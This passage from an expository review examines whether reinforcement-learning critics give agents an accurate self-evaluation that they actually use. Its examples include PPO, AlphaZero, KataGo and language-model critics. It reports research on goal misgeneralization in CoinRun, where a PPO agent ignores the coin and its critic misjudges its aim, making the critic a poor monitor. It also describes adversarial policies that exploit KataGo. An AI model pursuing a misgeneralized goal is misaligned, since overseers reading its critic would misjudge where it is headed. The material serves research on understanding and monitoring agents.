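Another approach is to tell the critic which policy it is judging. Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, give the value function the policy's weights $\theta$ as an extra input:

$$V(s, \theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ \text{policy weights } \theta\big]$$

An ordinary critic gradually overwrites what it learned about earlier policies. This value function can keep estimates for many policies at once, and can estimate the value of policies that have never acted. To test that, Faccio and colleagues paused the training of a simulated swimming robot and created five new policies with random weights. They improved these policies only by following the value function's gradient, which indicates how the predicted return would change with each weight. Without acting in the environment during this process,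 the new policies reached an average return of 297, while the best policy seen in training had reached 225. These policies were very simple, though. With deeper networks, the method gave similar results only in the easiest environments, and it works less well as the number of weights grows.

Later work therefore compresses the policy first. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) describes a policy by the actions it takes in a few learned test states. Tang, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function*, learn a compact code for each policy and give it to the critic. When the policy changes, so does its code, and the critic's estimate can change before the new policy has collected any rewards. They prove that the new estimate is at least as close to the new policy's true value as the old estimate was, whenever the critic's errors on the two policies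 add up to no more than the difference between the policies' true values. That condition can fail in practice, but PPO with this kind of critic collected about 40% more reward than standard PPO in most of their tasks.

The approach has had mixed results, though they have improved since 2023. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that several of the earlier methods were uncompetitive with a standard algorithm in a 2023 benchmark. *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2025) made the original idea competitive with PPO on a simulated four-legged walker by running 4,096 slightly different policies in parallel. With fewer than about 2,000, the walker struggled to reach a quarter of the maximum return. Bai and colleagues' method matched or beat strong baselines on eight tasks with simulated dogs and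 humanoids, though they warn against crediting the policy input alone.

None of these critics would help the impaired jumper. Motor noise doesn't change the policy's weights or the commands it would issue in any test state, so $V(s, \theta)$ would still be 0.9. Taking the policy as input makes a critic sensitive to changes in what the agent has learned, but the critic needs another source of information about changes in the agent's body.

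### Judging an agent by its record

A record of successes and failures reflects both kinds of change. The value model in *$V_0$* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) takes as input a record of 256 earlier questions, each marked with whether a given language model answered it correctly. It then estimates that language model's chance of answering a new question correctly. When the language model improves, only the record has to change, and the value model's weights can stay fixed.

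One test of $V_0$ comes close to the own-prospects condition. $V_0$ must predict which of two versions of the same language model, taken from different points in training, is more likely to get a question right. Estimating the question's difficulty doesn't help, because both versions get the same question. On questions kept out of training, $V_0$ ordered 80% to 90% of such pairs correctly, depending on the language model. A conventional critic, retrained at every step to keep up, ordered 30% to 51% correctly. $V_0$ was less accurate at predicting which questions a given version would get right. It ranked a success above a failure about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

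In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show how much a critic's accuracy depends on information about its actor. They asked GPT-5 to estimate how likely a much smaller model, the actor, was to finish a half-written mathematics solution correctly. GPT-5 was probably better at mathematics, but it had not been trained on the actor's results. Its mean squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when the prompt included the actor's size and average success rate. A small critic trained on those results reached 0.051 with the same information in the prompt and 0.058 without it, presumably because its weights already held most of the relevant information about the actor.

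### When the opponent is oneself

In a two-player game, the value also depends on the opponent. AlphaZero learns from games against itself, so its value output estimates the result when its current policy $\pi$ plays both sides. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) define it this way in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*. One could write this value as $V^{\pi,\pi}(s)$, and AlphaZero's expected result against a player with policy $\mu$ as $V^{\pi,\mu}(s)$.

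This value can depend on skill. A king, bishop and knight can usually force checkmate against a lone king, so the optimal value of such a position is +1, but the technique is difficult. Two experts would nearly always reach checkmate, while two beginners would often draw, so the beginners' self-play value might be 0.3. In the opening position, the value is largely independent of skill, because two equally matched players score close to even whether they are beginners or grandmasters. A program that became much worse would still score close to even against an equally bad copy of itself, so its self-play value can stay the same while its chances against other opponents fall sharply.

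The policy that AlphaZero's value describes also differs slightly from the one that plays in a match. Its training games include random moves for exploration, so, as Trudeau and Bowling note, it learns the value of a weaker policy. Those games do use search, however. As with the noisy motors, switching off the search makes AlphaZero play far worse but doesn't change its value output for any given position.

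### Is every on-policy value about the agent?

One could object that an on-policy value is about the agent because $V^\pi$ is defined in terms of the agent's policy $\pi$. For example, a critic trained on one robot's jumps learns only that robot's success rate.

This is true of the quantity that the critic learns to predict. But the learned function $V_\phi(s)$ takes only the state as input, and the agent's skill was roughly constant in the training data, so what the critic can distinguish is wide gaps from narrow ones. An output of 0.9 could mean an average gap and a good jumper, or a narrow gap and a poor jumper, and the critic need not represent the difference. Similarly, a card listing a runner's personal best times is about that runner, and another runner's card would show other times, but the card would not change if the runner broke an ankle.

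The own-prospects condition requires the estimate to fall when the agent gets worse, which the card does not provide. A frozen critic that sees only the state fails this condition. The same critic can meet it slowly if it keeps learning, and a critic with a memory can meet it within a few attempts for the kinds of impairment it encountered in training. How much this matters depends on how much the agent can change after training. A game program that runs with the same weights, the same search and similar opponents may never need an updated card, but a walking robot may need one because its joints start to wear from the first day of use.

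## Whether the estimates match what happens

An estimate can be about the right agent and still be wrong. Comparing an agent's estimates with its results tests the accuracy condition, but a critic can do well on one kind of comparison and badly on another.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose half of an agent's episodes are easy and half are hard, and it succeeds in 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. Always outputting 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, since it matches the overall success rate, but it has no discrimination. Outputting 0.9 for easy episodes and 0.3 for hard ones is also perfectly calibrated, and it separates the two kinds.

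The *Brier score* reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. The constant output scores $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. The varying output scores 0.09 on the easy half and 0.21 on the hard half, which averages 0.15.

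The *AUC* is a common measure of discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Output on easy / hard episodes | Calibrated? | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.6 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 / 0.3 | Yes | 0.81 | 0.15 |
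| 0.5 / 0.1 | No | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The last output ranks episodes as well as the second does, but its Brier score is worse than the constant's. Replacing its 0.5 with 0.9 and its 0.1 with 0.3 would fix this, but replacing the constant with another value could not make it distinguish between episodes.

Even the best possible estimate rarely scores zero, because easy episodes sometimes fail. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, split the expected squared error of a critic that predicts success $R$ into two parts:

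$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - V_\phi(s))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi(s) - V^\pi(s))^2\big]$$

The variance term measures chance, and the other term measures the critic's own error. If the state shows only whether an episode is easy or hard, the score of 0.15 is entirely due to chance. Researchers can't separate the two terms from a single outcome per state, so they often restart the agent many times from the same state and use its average result as a reference.

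### Checking a discounted return

If later rewards are discounted, a value is no longer a probability. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for success, an output of 0.7 could mean a 70% chance of succeeding immediately or certain success about 35 steps later. The output therefore has to be compared with an average of discounted returns, which is easy enough to compute in a simulator. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026), for example, uses 1,500 simulated runs of 31 steps each on a small test problem.

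Outside a simulator, it is often impossible to restart from the same state. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the Bellman equation instead. They group states by the critic's output $v(s)$ and check whether, within each group, the output equals the average of the next reward plus the discounted next output:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r + \gamma\, v(s') \mid v(s)\big]$$

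This is a weaker requirement than accuracy, since errors in individual states can cancel within a group. The gap can also be small when the error is large. If a critic is too high by exactly 1 in every state, the right-hand side is too high by $\gamma$, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the two sides differ by only 0.01. Van der Laan and Kallus's bound on the critic's total error multiplies the gap by at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here. They also show that recalibrating can correct the scale of a critic's outputs but can't recover a difference between states that received the same output.

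### Why choosing the highest estimate inflates it

Some training methods push a critic's estimates upwards. An agent learning the optimal value often trains on the highest of several estimated action values, which is likely to be an overestimate.

Suppose two actions are each worth 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. Each estimate is correct on average, but the higher of the two is 0.6 three times in four, so it averages 0.55. With ten such actions, the highest estimate is almost always 0.6. Bootstrapping then puts this overestimate into the training targets for earlier states.

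*Double Q-learning* reduces this bias by training two estimates, choosing the action with one and taking its value from the other. If their errors are independent, the average in the example returns to 0.5. A later variant, clipped double Q-learning, takes the lower of the two estimates. The algorithm TD3 uses it to limit critic errors (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Hista and Numca*). In the example, choosing an action with one estimate and then taking the lower of that action's two values gives 0.475 on average, so this variant tends to underestimate.

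PPO's critic avoids this bias because it learns from the returns of the agent's own actions, without taking a maximum. The bias can return when an agent uses any noisy critic to pick its best option, since the chosen option will tend to do worse than predicted.

### Critics in training

A critic can be useful for training without being very accurate. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) studied critics used to train simulated walking robots with PPO and a related algorithm. On a two-legged walker, the critics' estimates fitted their training targets well, even on unseen data, but were off from the true returns by about 50%. The targets were partly made from the critic's own earlier outputs, so fitting them well didn't guarantee accuracy. Even so, agents trained with a critic earned almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without one.

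Recent measurements come mostly from language models learning to solve mathematics problems. The state is the problem plus the text written so far. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and is not discounted, so the critic estimates the probability of success.

Chen and colleagues sampled about 5,000 partial solutions to roughly 1,000 problems and had the same small language model continue each one 20 times. On unseen data, a PPO critic's estimates differed from the measured success rates by 0.161 on average. Using the model's average success rate on each problem, regardless of the partial solution, gave an error of 0.164. Success rates measured from 20 continuations are noisy, with a standard error of 0.11 when the true chance of success is 50%. The test could still distinguish a better method, since averaging the results of attempts that had reached the same intermediate numbers reduced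 the error to 0.136.

Liang and colleagues used 256 continuations per state, which made the reference much more reliable. Near the end of an answer, their PPO critic had a mean squared error of about 0.15, or a typical miss of almost 0.4. It ranked partial answers from successful attempts above those from failed ones 78% of the time. When they also gave the critic other attempts at the same problem, marked right or wrong, its mean squared error fell to 0.05 and its ranking accuracy rose to 94%, so much of the ordinary critic's error was avoidable.

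One reason may be that these critics respond too little to what happens within an answer. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found answers in which the chance of success jumped from one step to the next while the critic's output stayed almost flat. They trace this partly to the training target, which is the same final result $R$ at every position. If the critic's outputs $v_t$ over an answer average $\bar v$, their mean squared error is

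$$L_{\text{answer}} = (R - \bar v)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_t(v_t)$$

The variance term penalises any variation within the answer. This can't fully explain the flattening, because over enough attempts the squared error is still smallest at the true values, but it could matter a lot when training is limited. Training the critic on only a few widely spaced positions per answer reduced its error by 11% to 36%, depending on how far the answer had progressed. The same flattening appeared in a maze game with known values and was worse in larger mazes.

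A critic can also look much better than it is if the problems vary in difficulty. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports an AUC of 0.96 for a critic given only the first 256 tokens (word fragments) of each answer. Among attempts at the same problem, however, the AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. Over 99% of the variation in the critic's output was between problems. After 4,096 tokens, the AUC within problems had reached 0.84. The output therefore mainly indicated the problem's difficulty at first, and became informative about the attempt in progress only later.

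In the same experiments, the critic's ranking improved slightly over 100 steps of training while its calibration worsened. Its overall AUC rose from 0.923 to 0.930, but the share of its outputs that fell outside the range from 0 to 1, and so could not be probabilities, rose from 4% to 56%.

### Optimal play with wrong values

Tic-Tac-Toe, unlike most games, is small enough that the true value of every position can be calculated. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) used these values to check AlphaZero's value head in every legal position. After training, the program played optimally against a perfect opponent, but in about 4% of positions its value estimate had a squared error above 3, on a scale where the maximum is 4. In such cases the estimate was close to a loss in a won position, or the reverse. Errors were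 largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training.

In some positions the policy head chose the winning move while the value head predicted a loss. Grupen and colleagues call this *policy-value misalignment*. To measure it, they turn the value head into a second policy, $\pi_v$, which looks one move ahead and favours moves that lead to positions with higher values. They then compute how far the search policy $\pi_p$ diverges from it:

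$$\pi_v(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{v(s'_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s'_b)}}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_p \,\|\, \pi_v) = \sum_a \pi_p(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi_p(a \mid s)}{\pi_v(a \mid s)}$$

Here $s'_a$ is the position after move $a$. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. It is a rather blunt measure, and weaker evidence than the direct comparison with true values, because values run only from −1 to 1. If one move wins and four lose, even perfect values give the winning move a probability of only 65% under $\pi_v$, so a search policy that always plays it has a divergence of 0.43. In line with this, a version of AlphaZero that trained from random starting positions made almost no large value errors but had a higher divergence than the standard version.

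For larger games, Grupen and colleagues made a trained AlphaZero play the move with the lowest search probability at every turn, which took it into unfamiliar positions. In 100,000 games of Connect Four, they found 52,768 endgame positions with a squared error above 1. They were looking for errors, so the number doesn't indicate how common errors are in ordinary play.

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) matched KataGo against a program that solves certain Go endgames exactly. From one set of winning positions, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of games. In one especially hard puzzle, its estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move, including the only winning one. In another, KataGo switched from a winning move to a losing one when it searched longer, and its estimates for the losing moves remained high.

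The solver gives a position's value under optimal play, whereas KataGo learns the value under its own play. KataGo's low estimate in the first puzzle could therefore be about right as a self-evaluation if it would miss the winning move. Its high estimates for losing moves are harder to defend, at least against an opponent that plays perfectly.

### Go programs that are sure of a lost game

The best-known failures of this kind come from games against opponents trained to exploit KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, whose network the attacker could query during its own search. The attacker, which loses to human amateurs, gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a superhuman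 setting. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. KataGo's average accuracy in ordinary games did not reveal this problem, because self-play rarely produces such positions.

KataGo's 99% estimate was badly wrong for the game it was playing, and an agent that relies on such an estimate needs it to be accurate for the current game. The estimate could still have been fair for self-play, which KataGo's value head learns to predict, because another copy of KataGo might also have missed the capture.

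KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions that arise in the attack. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a later network that used a little search. But after the attacker was trained further against the defended networks, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training, along with two others:

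- **Training on attack positions.** A new attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, which examined 65,536 positions per move.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers. A newly trained one won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program.
- **A different kind of network.** Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The ring attack still worked.

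They suggest that self-play may be the remaining cause, since a program that only plays opponents with its own blind spots has little chance to discover them. These results predate 2025, and better defences may have been developed since. But they show that a program can learn to judge the positions in one attack correctly and still misjudge those in slight variations of it.

### Accurate predictions and good choices

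A critic that predicts overall results well may still be poor at comparing the actions available in one state, which an agent has to do to choose between them. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) tests this by replaying moments of a simulated fire with different actions. Four critics explained 91% to 95% of the variation in the team's return, but their errors about the effects of individual actions were 9 to 16 times as large as the error from assuming that no action made any difference. The replays were noisy, but noise alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

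An agent can also choose well with poorly calibrated estimates. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose policy proposes several short sequences of movements and whose critic selects the one with the highest predicted return. If every prediction in a state were 0.2 too high, the robot would make the same choice. On three real tasks, this system succeeded 10 to 34 percentage points more often than one that only imitated people, but it also used a better way of collecting training data, so the critic doesn't account for the whole gain. The absolute values of the estimates matter when an agent compares them with a fixed threshold, for example to decide whether to resign a game, stop computing or abort a task.

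Accuracy also doesn't show that an agent uses an estimate. The Brier score and the AUC are calculated only from a record of outputs and results, so a critic can score well on both even if nothing reads its output at run time.

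## Critics that are used only in training

PPO is a policy-gradient method. It changes the policy's weights in small steps that make better actions more probable. The critic's output affects these steps through the advantage.

### From a prediction to an update

The advantage of an action is the difference between its value and the value of the state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The advantage is positive if the action is better than what the policy does on average in that state. The exact values of the action and of that average are unknown, so the simplest algorithms estimate the advantage from a single attempt, as the observed return minus the critic's output. Suppose the critic outputs 0.7 for a robot at the edge of a gap. The robot jumps, lands, and receives a return of 1. The estimated advantage is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the algorithm makes jumping more probable. If the robot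 had fallen and received a return of 0, the estimate would have been 0 − 0.7 = −0.7.

The update to the policy's weights $\theta$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ makes the chosen action more probable. The sign of the estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one, and its size and the learning rate $\eta$ scale the step. Suppose the robot jumps 60% of the time and otherwise takes the bridge, and that its only weights are one score for each action. With a learning rate of 1, the successful jump raises the probability of jumping to about 66%, while a fall would lower it to about 46%. Real updates are usually much smaller. If the robot lands 70% of its jumps, the changes to the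 scores cancel out on average, because jumping is then as good as the critic predicted.

An algorithm can also learn from the returns alone, but a single return is a noisy measure of how good an action was. Liu's *Actor-Critic Methods* presents the critic as a way to reduce this noise.

In longer episodes, the critic can also supply estimates along the way. The error in its prediction at one step is

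$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) adds up these errors, giving less weight to later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}$$

Suppose the critic's output rises from 0.7 at the edge to 0.9 in mid-air, and the robot then lands for a reward of 1. Without discounting, the temporal-difference errors are 0.2 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage at the edge is 0.3, which is the return minus the first prediction. With $\lambda = 0$, it is 0.2, which depends on the critic's mid-air estimate and not on the landing. Raising $\lambda$ makes the advantage more sensitive to noise in actual outcomes and less sensitive to the critic's errors.

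### What runs after training

A trained agent of this kind chooses its action by sampling from the policy:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The critic's output does not appear here, so deleting the critic, or setting its output to 0.2 or 0.9, does not change the probability of any action. This follows from how the program works, so no experiment is needed to show that the critic fails the use condition.

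The conclusion would not hold if another component used the critic's output, as AlphaZero's search does. Neumann and Gros (2024) caution in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that AlphaZero's value head is not equivalent to the value network of an actor-critic method.

When developers train a language model with PPO, the critic's estimates usually come too late to affect the answer they concern. According to Besta and colleagues, the policy writes a response, and the critic then processes all of it in one pass, giving an estimate for every position in the text. The estimate for the fiftieth word depends only on the text up to that point, but the critic normally computes it after the policy has finished writing. The estimate can change how the policy answers later questions, once the policy has been updated.

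These critics are often large language models themselves. According to Besta and colleagues, using one roughly doubles the computation in the stage that updates the weights. After training, running the critic alongside the policy would require more computation for every answer without changing the answer.

In October 2026, Meta researchers published a critic for research agents that looks better suited to guiding decisions. In their paper, *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026), a language model directs a long research project. At each decision point, it receives a selection of the evidence so far and either writes a work order for the next investigation or ends the project. A separate coding agent carries out the work order, which may take many experiments.

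The critic receives the same evidence as the policy and forecasts how much further improvement the project will bring. Samanta and colleagues define this as the improvement expected if the present policy continues, not the most that any researcher could achieve. The forecast is therefore close to what the own-prospects condition requires. On unseen projects, the critic's typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 lower than that of a similar critic that made a forecast at every token.

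Such a forecast would be useful for deciding when to stop, since an expected improvement close to zero is a good reason to end a project. But the published procedure samples each decision, including the decision to stop, from the policy without showing it a forecast. The critic also doesn't compare possible work orders. Training uses its forecasts to calculate advantages. In the version called MIRA-AC, one language model learns to make both forecasts and decisions, so training the critic also changes weights that the policy uses. Showing the policy its own forecast before each decision would probably require few additions, but it would change the agent's design.

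### The coin and the wall

A video-game experiment gives reason to doubt that a critic's output reveals what a trained agent is trying to do if the critic doesn't affect the agent's choices.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained with PPO to play CoinRun from screen images. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

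Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It generally ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made this mistake much less common, so the agent could learn to look for the coin. It had not needed to in the original training, because running to the right always worked.

The critic made a related mistake. The researchers compared its average output on 950 images from different stages of a level, some with a coin in view and some without. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin didn't discernibly change it at any stage. An agent that reaches the end of a level and finds no coin has little prospect of a reward, so the correct value would be close to zero. But in training, the critic could predict the reward from the agent's position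 alone.

The actor and critic could still have learned the same wrong goal, reaching the end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's output was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been. An agent that was steering toward the states its critic rated highest should have stopped there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

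Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. Neither had learned to value the coin. They add that such a mismatch could lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

Anyone who inferred the agent's aim from its critic would have expected it to stop at the wall, and would have been wrong every time. The critic also predicted a reward at the end of levels that had no coin there, so it was an unreliable indicator of whether the agent would succeed. A monitoring program could still use a critic's output to forecast an agent's success, but this critic's forecasts would have failed in the unfamiliar levels, where a warning was most useful.

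The wall test is limited evidence because it comes from one game, and training included nothing beyond the wall, so neither the actor nor the critic had any feedback about what lay there. In training, a high value just before the wall also meant that the coin was one step away, and the agent had to take that step to get the reward, so the high value wasn't a reason to stay. Still, an agent that compared the critic's outputs along the way would have had a reason to turn back after passing the wall, and this agent never turned back.

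### Does the policy store the critic's judgements?

One could object that the critic does guide the agent's actions, only indirectly. Leaving aside the limits that PPO places on updates, the policy's final weights are its starting weights plus the sum of all the updates:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_0 + \eta \sum_i \hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The critic helped to calculate every $\hat A_i$ in this sum. On this view, the policy consists largely of the critic's past evaluations, stored as weights, and the agent relies on them whenever it acts. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, similarly describes reward as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

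The research agents provide some evidence for this. Samanta and colleagues trained several versions of the policy with different critics, keeping the rest of the system the same. On tasks that involved working out a network of causes and effects from data, the policy solved 63 when trained with a critic that made a forecast at every word fragment, and 84 when trained with a similar critic that made one forecast per research decision. On tasks that involved finding formulas that fit data, the first critic led to the better result, with 55 solved against 50. No critic chose any work orders in these tests, so any effect of the critic must have come through the policy's weights. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so chance may account for part of these differences.

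However, the critic contributes less to the sum than it appears to. Its output for the current state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels out on average. Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability, and left always earns 1 while right always earns 0. If the critic outputs 0.5, the advantage is 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right, and each pushes the policy towards left by 0.5. If the critic wrongly outputs 0.9, the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9, which still push the policy towards left by 0.5 on average.

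With $\lambda = 1$, the weights mainly accumulate the effect of the rewards, and the critic affects how noisy the process is. This effect on noise can matter a great deal, as it did for the simulated walking robots. With a lower $\lambda$, the critic's estimates of later states partly replace the actual outcomes, so its errors can change which actions the policy learns to prefer. MIRA-AC moves $\lambda$ closer to 1 for longer projects.

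The CoinRun agent also shows that a policy can behave differently from what its critic's estimates would favour. Those estimates were used in the updates that trained the agent, but its behaviour departed from them when it was placed in a new environment.

The more important reply is that a policy trained on a critic's past estimates can't respond to a new one if the critic is used only in training. Suppose an engineer gives the robot with the damaged legs a perfect critic, whose output at the edge of the gap drops from 0.9 to 0.5 as soon as the damage occurs. If the policy's weights are frozen and it still receives the same view of the gap, the robot will jump exactly as often as before. The critic's earlier estimates still help explain why the robot jumps, but they don't take the damage into account.

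An agent that keeps learning is a partial exception. If the critic's output drops to 0.5, the estimated advantage of each later jump will change, and the policy may change over many updates. The estimate would then influence what the robot does next week, but not whether it makes the current jump, which is the choice the use condition concerns.

The policy network could still compute its own estimate and act on it. But that estimate would be separate from the critic's, and the critic's output would not show that it exists.

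### Is the critic part of the agent?

Whether a critic's estimate is the agent's own also depends on what counts as part of the agent. Writers on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, differ on what to include.

In a post about policy-gradient methods such as PPO, Turner argues that trained agents will not, in general, have reward as their main goal, because reward is a signal that shapes the computations inside a network. The trained agent in this argument is the policy network. Turner doesn't settle the status of the critic, but on this view the critic, like the reward, is one of the things that shaped the agent.

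Steve Byrnes, who studies what the brain can teach researchers about AI alignment, defines the agent more broadly. In a comment on Turner's post, he says the code for one kind of agent might contain a learned world model, actor-critic parts, a reward calculation and various supporting pieces. He would call the whole program an RL agent. His comment was part of an argument about human motivation and concerned agents that use a world model, which PPO does not require.

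This wider boundary makes sense for the kind of system Byrnes has in mind. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his view of the brain, in which one large subsystem models the world, generates plans and predicts how well they will work. If the brain uses those predictions to choose between plans, excluding the predictor from the agent would exclude part of the agent's decision-making.

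A related post, *Human preferences as RL critic values*, suggests that a critic may govern most human behaviour. If a brain-like AI worked the same way, its designers could concentrate on aligning the critic, which would be simpler than understanding everything else in the system. The proposal depends on how much of the behaviour the critic governs. In the post's discussion, its author estimates that the critic governs the vast majority of mammalian behaviour, replying to a commenter who seemed to think that much of it is outside the critic's control.

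Richard Ngo, another commenter on Turner's post, avoids the ambiguity by discussing the goals of the learning algorithm and the policy separately and calling neither an "RL agent". *Reward is the optimization target* similarly distinguishes the methods that train a policy from the system that runs it afterwards. The question is then which components the running system contains and what they do there.

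Turner's boundary fits a PPO policy after training, and Byrnes's fits a planner that uses its critic to choose. The choice of boundary makes little difference to whether the PPO critic's estimate counts as self-evaluation, because the estimate fails the use condition either way. If the critic is part of the agent, the agent has an estimate that doesn't affect its choices, like the delivery robot with a weather forecast that its planner never receives. If the critic is not part of the agent, the estimate isn't the agent's.

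The difference between the two kinds of system matters much more for the proposal to align an AI through its critic. Changing the critic could change the next decision of a planner that picks whichever plan has the highest predicted value, but it would not affect a trained PPO agent's decisions until training resumed. In CoinRun, designers who relied on the critic would also have been wrong about where the agent was going.

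## Shared and separate networks for acting and evaluating

A policy trained with PPO never receives its critic's output, but it may still contain much of what the critic learned. In many agents the policy and critic share layers, so training the critic also shapes the features the policy uses to choose actions. The policy could in principle use those features to estimate how well it will do. Researchers have tried several ways of connecting the policy to the critic, mainly to make agents learn faster, and their measurements roughly indicate how much information about value ends up in the policy.

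### Where the gradients go

Take an agent with a shared trunk, and let $\eta$ stand for the trunk's weights, $\omega$ for the policy head's and $\xi$ for the value head's. Each head learns only from its own loss, while the trunk learns from both:

$$\Delta\omega \propto -\nabla_\omega L_{\text{policy}}, \qquad \Delta\xi \propto -\nabla_\xi L_{\text{value}}, \qquad \Delta\eta \propto -\nabla_\eta\big(L_{\text{policy}} + c\,L_{\text{value}}\big)$$

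When a policy and a value estimate share a network, their gradients can pull the same weight in opposite directions, and the policy's gradient is much noisier. On three Atari games, *DNA* (Aitchison and Sweetser, 2022) found that the noise was about 220 times as large as the true gradient for the policy and 17.5 times as large for the value estimate.

With fully separate networks, each weight receives the gradient of only one loss. The value error can't change the policy's features, and the critic affects the policy only through the advantage $\hat A_t$.

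A compromise is to keep the policy and critic in separate networks but add a value head to the policy network. Training this head sends a value gradient into the policy's trunk, and the designer can choose how often and how strongly. This is a kind of *distillation*, in which one network learns to reproduce what another has learned. Aitchison and Sweetser train the added head on the critic's outputs, while other versions train it on the same targets as the critic.

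### A value head that only trains features

The best-known design of this kind is PPG, which Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Phasic Policy Gradient*. PPG alternates between two phases. During the policy phase, it runs ordinary PPO with separate networks. After 32 rounds of this comes an auxiliary phase, which trains the policy network's extra value head on all the data from those rounds:

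$$L_{\text{joint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_{\text{aux}}(s_t) - \hat V_t)^2\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

Here $\hat V_t$ is the critic's training target, and the divergence term penalises changes to the action probabilities. The auxiliary phase therefore changes the policy's features but largely preserves its behaviour. The policy does not use the extra head's output to choose actions, and the advantages come from the separate critic. Cobbe and colleagues write that, apart from training features, the head "has no other purpose". KataGo's prediction of the opponent's reply also serves only to train features.

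Cobbe and colleagues tested PPG on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly all of them. PPO with separate networks and no extra head did so much worse than PPO with a shared trunk that they described sharing as critical in these games. They suspect sharing matters here because the agents learn from images, since agents with simpler inputs often work well without it.

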